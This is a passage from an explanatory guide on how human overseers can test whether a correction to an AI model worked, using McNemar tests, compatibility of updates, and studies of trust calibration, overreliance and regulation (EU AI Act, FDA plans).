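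The old version may be hard to get. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) point out in *What Lies Beneath?* that exhaustive benchmarking can be impractical or expensive, and that developers therefore often release updates with little or no announcement. An overseer who relies on someone else's model should run the test cases in advance and save the outputs, because the developer may withdraw the old version without warning. The comparison is easier with an agent that keeps notes. The old version of OpenClaw, for example, is the same agent without the new rule in its memory file.

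### What 200 cases can show

Suppose an overseer draws 200 fresh cases at random from ordinary work. The old version gets 160 right and the new one 168:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 154 | 6 |
| **Old version wrong** | 14 | 26 |

The revision has fixed 14 errors and introduced 6, a net gain of 4 percentage points. The other 180 cases say nothing about which version is better, because both versions got them right or both got them wrong. If the revision made no difference to accuracy, each of the 20 changed cases would be as likely to be a new error as a fix, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often 20 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6, in either direction:

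*p* = 2 × (number of ways to get 6 or fewer heads) ÷ 2²⁰ = 2 × 60,460 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.12

A split this uneven would happen about 12% of the time by chance, so the test doesn't show that the model improved. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of about 0.3 points to a gain of about 8.3.

The best estimate is still a gain of 4 points, so an overseer who has to pick one of the two versions should probably pick the new one. Whether to check its work less is a separate decision that depends on how often it is wrong. The new version was right on 84% of these cases, and its accuracy on all ordinary work could plausibly be from 78% to 88%.

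The overseer can also compare the result with the written estimates. Someone who estimated 80% before the revision and 90% after it expected a gain of 10 points. That is 6 points too high if the model really gained 4, and almost 2 too high if it gained 8.3. This overseer overestimated the improvement, even though the test doesn't show exactly how large it was.

If the overseer instead tested 400 cases and the counts doubled to 28 fixes and 12 new errors, *p* would fall to about 0.017. The overseer would need about 500 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of this size. These figures assume that both versions are tested on the same cases, so neither can look better because its cases were easier. With a different sample for each version, the overseer would need about three times as many cases per version to estimate the gain as precisely.

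Serious but rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose OpenClaw waits for permission in all of 100 test runs. If its true failure rate were *f*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *f* is about 3%. So the overseer can say with 95% confidence only that the agent fails in no more than about 3% of runs like these. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. Even then, the result applies only if the tests resemble real use. The agent lost Yue's original instruction because its context window filled up, and a hundred short test inboxes would never have filled it.

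Repeating the test after every revision creates further problems. If an overseer tests 20 useless revisions and accepts any result with *p* below 0.05, up to one of them, on average, will look like a real change. Also, once the overseer has corrected an error found in the test, the case that revealed it is no longer a fresh test for the next revision.

### Why retesting the corrected cases misleads

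If a model repeats its mistake when retried on the example that prompted a correction, the correction failed. A right answer is much weaker evidence that the correction worked, because that example is the one most likely to have improved.

The choice of cases also favours the new version. The old version got every corrected case wrong, so the new version can fix errors in this group but can't introduce any. The overseer would see only the bottom row of the table above. A revision that fixed 10 of these cases and broke 50 outside the group would look like a complete success.

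Chance can produce the same impression, because language models often give different answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers each question of some type correctly three times out of four. An overseer collects the questions it got wrong, corrects the model and asks them again. Even if the correction did nothing, the model will get about three quarters of them right. To find out how much of an apparent improvement is due to chance, the overseer can run the old version twice on the same cases and count how many errors from the first run disappear in the second.

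### Cases near the fault and far from it

Overseers can test a correction on cases similar to the original fault to see whether it generalises, and on cases unlike the fault to see whether it did damage elsewhere. For OpenClaw's new rule, the similar cases might be other jobs in which the user tells the agent to wait for approval, while the others might test whether the agent still recognises important mail.

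Overseers should not simply add the two groups together, since they may have tested far more near cases than they would meet at work. Suppose that the 200 cases had instead been 100 of each kind, with the same total of 14 fixes and 6 new errors:

| | Errors fixed | Errors introduced | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 near cases | 12 | 1 | +11 points |
| 100 far cases | 2 | 5 | −3 points |

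If near cases make up only 5% of ordinary work, the estimated change in overall accuracy is 0.05 × 11 − 0.95 × 3, a loss of about 2.3 points. Near cases would have to make up more than 21% of the work for the revision to help overall. The improvement on near cases is very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* is about 0.003), but the loss on far cases easily could be (*p* is about 0.45). The overseer has good evidence that the correction reduced the fault, but needs to test more far cases before trusting the model more in general.

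Comparing versions on the cases where they differ most, as in Solomon and colleagues' salient-contrast demonstrations, can help an overseer find new errors. These cases can't be used to estimate average accuracy because they are chosen for being unusual.

The deliberately wrong corrections test whether the model's acceptance is evidence that a correction is right. If it accepts 19 of 20 right corrections and 12 of 20 wrong ones, the likelihood ratio from the earlier Bayesian analysis is 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6, so its agreement is only weak evidence that the overseer was right. The wrong corrections should be plausible, because most models can refuse an absurd one. Because 20 is a small sample, a model that refused all 20 might still accept up to 14% of wrong corrections. The overseer should send the wrong corrections only to a copy of the model, since one that reaches the real system's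 memory or training data could do lasting damage.

### How a better model can make a worse team

A revision can pass all these tests and still lead to more mistakes if it introduces errors where people don't check for them. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal and colleagues, 2019) calls an update compatible if it introduces no new errors. For example, if a model used to be wrong about blue squares, a compatible update might leave it wrong only about small blue squares. People who have learned to distrust it on blue squares are still safe. After an incompatible update, it might be wrong about another kind of object, one on which they have learned to trust it.

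Bansal and colleagues tested this with online workers who decided when to follow an AI's advice. They updated the AI partway through and compared these workers with others whose AI stayed the same. Compatible updates improved the team's performance, but incompatible ones made it worse, even though the AI had become more accurate.

The 200-case example shows how this can happen. Suppose the overseer knows exactly which kinds of case the old version gets wrong, checks and corrects all 40 of them, and lets the rest through unchecked. The team then makes no mistakes. The new version is right on eight more cases overall, but it makes six new errors, all in cases that nobody checks. The model's accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, while the team's falls from 100% to 97%. The overseer trusts the model on the unchecked cases as much as before, but this is now overtrust because the model has become less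 accurate on them.

No real overseer knows a model's errors this well. According to Bansal and colleagues, people more easily learn where an AI fails when a few simple features define its errors and it errs every time those features are present. An incompatible update should therefore do less harm when a model's mistakes were never predictable, because people had no reliable rule for the update to break.

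Developers can measure compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. In the example, this is 154 of 160, or 96%. Bansal and colleagues simulated updates in three high-stakes fields and found that training on more data improved the models, but compatibility could be surprisingly low. They proposed a training method that penalises new errors more heavily than old ones. Developers can use it to choose between versions with different balances of accuracy and compatibility, since raising one can lower the other. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve this trade-off by adapting the penalty to each user. In its simulations, this produced large gains for some groups of users and losses for others.

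Overseers who can't retrain a model can still read the six new errors from step 4. If the errors have something in common, overseers can add checks for similar cases. Reading the errors is more useful to them than being told that accuracy has risen by 4 points.

### Telling people how accurate a model is

Good test results don't help unless they change what the overseer believes and does. Researchers have tested several ways to make this happen, though mostly with systems that never changed.

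The simplest way to calibrate trust in a model is to state its accuracy. In large randomised experiments for *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) varied both the accuracy they stated for a model and the accuracy people saw in practice. They measured trust by questionnaire and by how often people changed their own predictions to match the model's. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the accuracy people observed. An overseer may therefore respond quite differently to the same test report after a run of good outputs than after a run of bad ones.

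People can also misread an accuracy figure. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. Stating the machine's accuracy raised their trust in its predictions even when the stated accuracy was only 50%, no better than guessing. Explaining the figure as a frequency reduced this effect, and a stated 50% then had almost the same effect as no figure. This is a reason to report a revision as "14 errors fixed and 6 introduced in 200 cases" rather than "now 84% accurate", although the participants weren't judging revisions.

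Warning people about a model's limitations seems to achieve less. In the skin-lesion study discussed earlier, Ventura and colleagues randomly assigned each participant one of five introductions. The fullest one showed that a small rotation, blur or change in brightness could greatly alter the AI's output. Compared with the introduction that gave no examples, it affected people's judgements of individual cases, but not consistently across measures. It had no reliable effect on their general trust once the researchers allowed for differences between participants. People didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either.

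The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% to 33% of the variation in how well calibrated their case-by-case judgements were, and the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than the introduction. But part of the difference may come from how calibration was measured. The AI's accuracy differed between sets, so the gap between rating and accuracy would vary even if everyone gave the same rating. The sets explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which suggests that people noticed the AI's quality to some extent, but much less than the larger figure implies.

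### Showing people the results

Participants in Ventura and colleagues' study judged the AI's accuracy without outcome feedback, which would have shown them which assessments were right. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared such feedback with explanations in two experiments, with 800 and 711 people. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date, then saw an AI's prediction and could revise their own. Some also saw which factors most influenced the AI's predictions, either in general or for that couple, and some learned after each answer what the couple had decided.

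Outcome feedback increased the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had no robust effect. Feedback improved accuracy less than it increased reliance. Among people who saw no explanations, the AI's advice reduced errors by 14.6% without feedback and by 18.5% with it. The additional benefit of feedback was significant in only one of the two experiments.

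Relying more on the AI was sensible here, because it was more accurate than the participants on average. But when following the AI made their answer worse, participants who got feedback relied on it less in the next case. One bad outcome is weak evidence about a system that is usually right, so overseers who see results one at a time may overreact to them. A summary of 200 cases should be less misleading, though Ahn and colleagues didn't test one.

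With enough feedback, people can learn to interpret quite misleading signals. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI's answer about which colour of dots was most numerous, along with its stated confidence. Participants said whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The numbers of dots were in fact equal and the AI was right half the time, so people could do well only by learning what its confidence meant. The table shows how often they judged it correctly:

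| Type of AI | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| More confident when wrong | 42% | 69% |

People learned within 50 trials to discount an overconfident AI. They had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. In that group, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

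The experiment is relevant to revisions because an update can change how often a model is right at a given level of stated confidence. An overseer who has learned to treat "90% sure" as right 75% of the time will have to relearn this if the new version is better calibrated, and may undertrust it until then. Li and Steyvers never changed an AI partway through the experiment, so we don't know how quickly people relearn. Their participants also had immediate feedback on every answer, which few overseers get.

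### Making people think before they follow

Another approach leaves people's opinion of the system alone and changes how they use it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, meaning designs that interrupt a quick decision and make people think. They analysed results from 199 online workers who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. One forcing design made people answer before they saw its suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds and a third showed the suggestion only if they asked for it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table shows how people did at choosing the ingredient to remove:

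| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing clearly reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse on the AI's mistakes than those who had no AI. Forcing improved performance when the AI was wrong but barely improved it overall, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points. For the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing didn't significantly reduce how often people followed a wrong suggestion.

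People tended to give lower ratings to the designs that protected them best, so overseers who can choose their own interface may pick one that makes overreliance easier. On average, forcing was also more helpful to people who enjoy mental effort than to those who don't.

None of these participants had corrected the AI or heard of an update. It seems reasonable to require overseers to answer before seeing the model's output for the first hundred or so cases after a revision. Answering first would protect them from new errors and provide answers for the comparison in step 3. Someone would need to test whether overseers would tolerate the extra work.

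### Explanations that change after an update

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, studied an announced update. They ran one experiment in which 361 people judged whether mushrooms were poisonous and two in which 394 and 412 people predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Everyone worked through 15 cases, heard that the model was updating, waited and then worked through 15 more. Within each experiment, all participants saw the same model predictions. The groups differed only in the explanations they saw after the update. Depending on the group, these included both of the two factors the old model would have listed, about one of them or almost none.

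How much the explanations changed had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model. It did affect stated trust in the loan experiments, where people had some idea of which factors should matter. Trust rose when the explanations moved from irrelevant factors, such as the month of the loan, to sensible ones, such as the credit score, and fell when they moved the other way. Among people who had understood the old model well, a move in either direction changed trust by about half a standard deviation. In the mushroom experiment, where few people could tell sensible factors from irrelevant ones, the amount of change affected neither trust nor reliance.

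In all three experiments, people who had understood the old model and noticed a bigger change in the explanations tended to think the model's accuracy had improved more. Wang and Yin suggest that people assume updates make models better and judge the size of the improvement by the amount of visible change. If so, a model that rewrites its whole answer after a correction may seem to have learned more than one that changes a single wrong figure. The finding is a correlation between questionnaire answers, and every group heard about the update, so the experiments can't show the effect of announcing it.

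### When beliefs or behaviour don't change

Overseers may also see good evidence but not respond to it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials completed by 240 people in grammar, travel planning and questions about images. On each trial, people saw an AI's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was right. They then estimated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

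Biswas and colleagues found that people changed their estimates, on average, about half as much as a Bayesian calculation recommended. The average was low mainly because people didn't change their estimates after 67.3% of the trials. When they did change an estimate, the change was close to the recommended size.

Biswas and colleagues stress that an unchanged report doesn't prove that a belief stayed the same. One right answer often justifies only a small change. In their calculation, someone who starts at 75% and gives that opinion the weight of ten earlier observations should move to (7.5 + 1) ÷ (10 + 1), or about 77%. Anyone who rounds to the nearest five would still answer 75%. But some people clearly adjusted too little. Those whose estimates never moved were off by 29.5 points on average at both the start and the end of a task, while the others' average error fell from 30.5 points to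 21.1.

Biswas and colleagues distinguish this from the problem of a person's belief changing while their reliance doesn't. An overseer might read that a revision failed, lower their estimate of the model and go on approving its work as before. More evidence might help an overseer whose belief hasn't changed, but when belief has changed and behaviour hasn't, the overseer probably needs a rule that connects the two, such as a set number of checks for each level of measured accuracy. The reanalysis doesn't measure how common this second problem is. To detect it, an organisation would have to record both what overseers think of the model and how many outputs they check.

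### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate to the system, overseers must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely on the system too much ("automation bias"). The article doesn't require anyone to retest a system after a correction or to measure whether overseers trust it appropriately.

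The Act also requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them in advance and the original assessment covered them. Most high-risk systems originally had to comply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as December 2027.

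In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can release the updates it describes without a new submission for each one. The FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, include a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol sets the performance an update must reach, and the maker should not release one that falls short.

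Submitting a plan is voluntary, and the guidance is a set of recommendations, but once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker has to follow it to use this route. The system resembles the procedure above in that the maker decides what counts as success before seeing the results. It mainly addresses whether the device still works safely, so a hospital would still have to find out for itself whether its doctors had begun to check an updated device too little.

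### The cost of checking

Checking every output forever would avoid most overtrust, but it would also waste much of the benefit of a better model. Suppose checking an output takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each missed error takes an hour to fix. Checking 100 outputs then takes 200 minutes and saves, on average, 48 minutes for each error among them, so it is worthwhile if the model is wrong more than about 4% of the time.

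Suppose the model's error rate was 6% before a revision. If the revision had no effect and the overseer stops checking, the overseer loses 88 minutes per 100 outputs. If the revision cut the rate to 3% and the overseer keeps checking everything, the loss is 56 minutes. In this example, stopping too soon wastes more than one and a half times as much time as checking for too long. If a missed error wasted ten hours, checking would be worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.4%, so the overseer should keep checking whether or not the revision worked.

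The test also takes time. An overseer needs about 300 cases to distinguish a 3% error rate from a 6% one with reasonable confidence, which takes ten hours at two minutes per case. If the overseer then stops checking and saves 56 minutes per 100 outputs, it would take about 1,100 outputs to recover the ten hours. Someone who uses a model only occasionally would do better to skip the test and keep checking as before.

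Overseers can get the same information with less work. If they keep checking after a revision, they are already grading fresh cases and only need to record the results. To compare two versions that give short answers, such as labels, they need to grade only the cases where the answers differ, because identical answers are either both right or both wrong. This measures the change in accuracy but not the accuracy of either version.

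Making each check easier may also reduce overreliance. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* reports five studies in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with a simulated AI. How much they overrelied on it depended on how hard the task and the explanations were and how much money they could earn. If a model shows which passages it changed and links each claim to its source, that may therefore do more to keep an overseer checking than a warning to be careful, although the studies didn't involve corrections.
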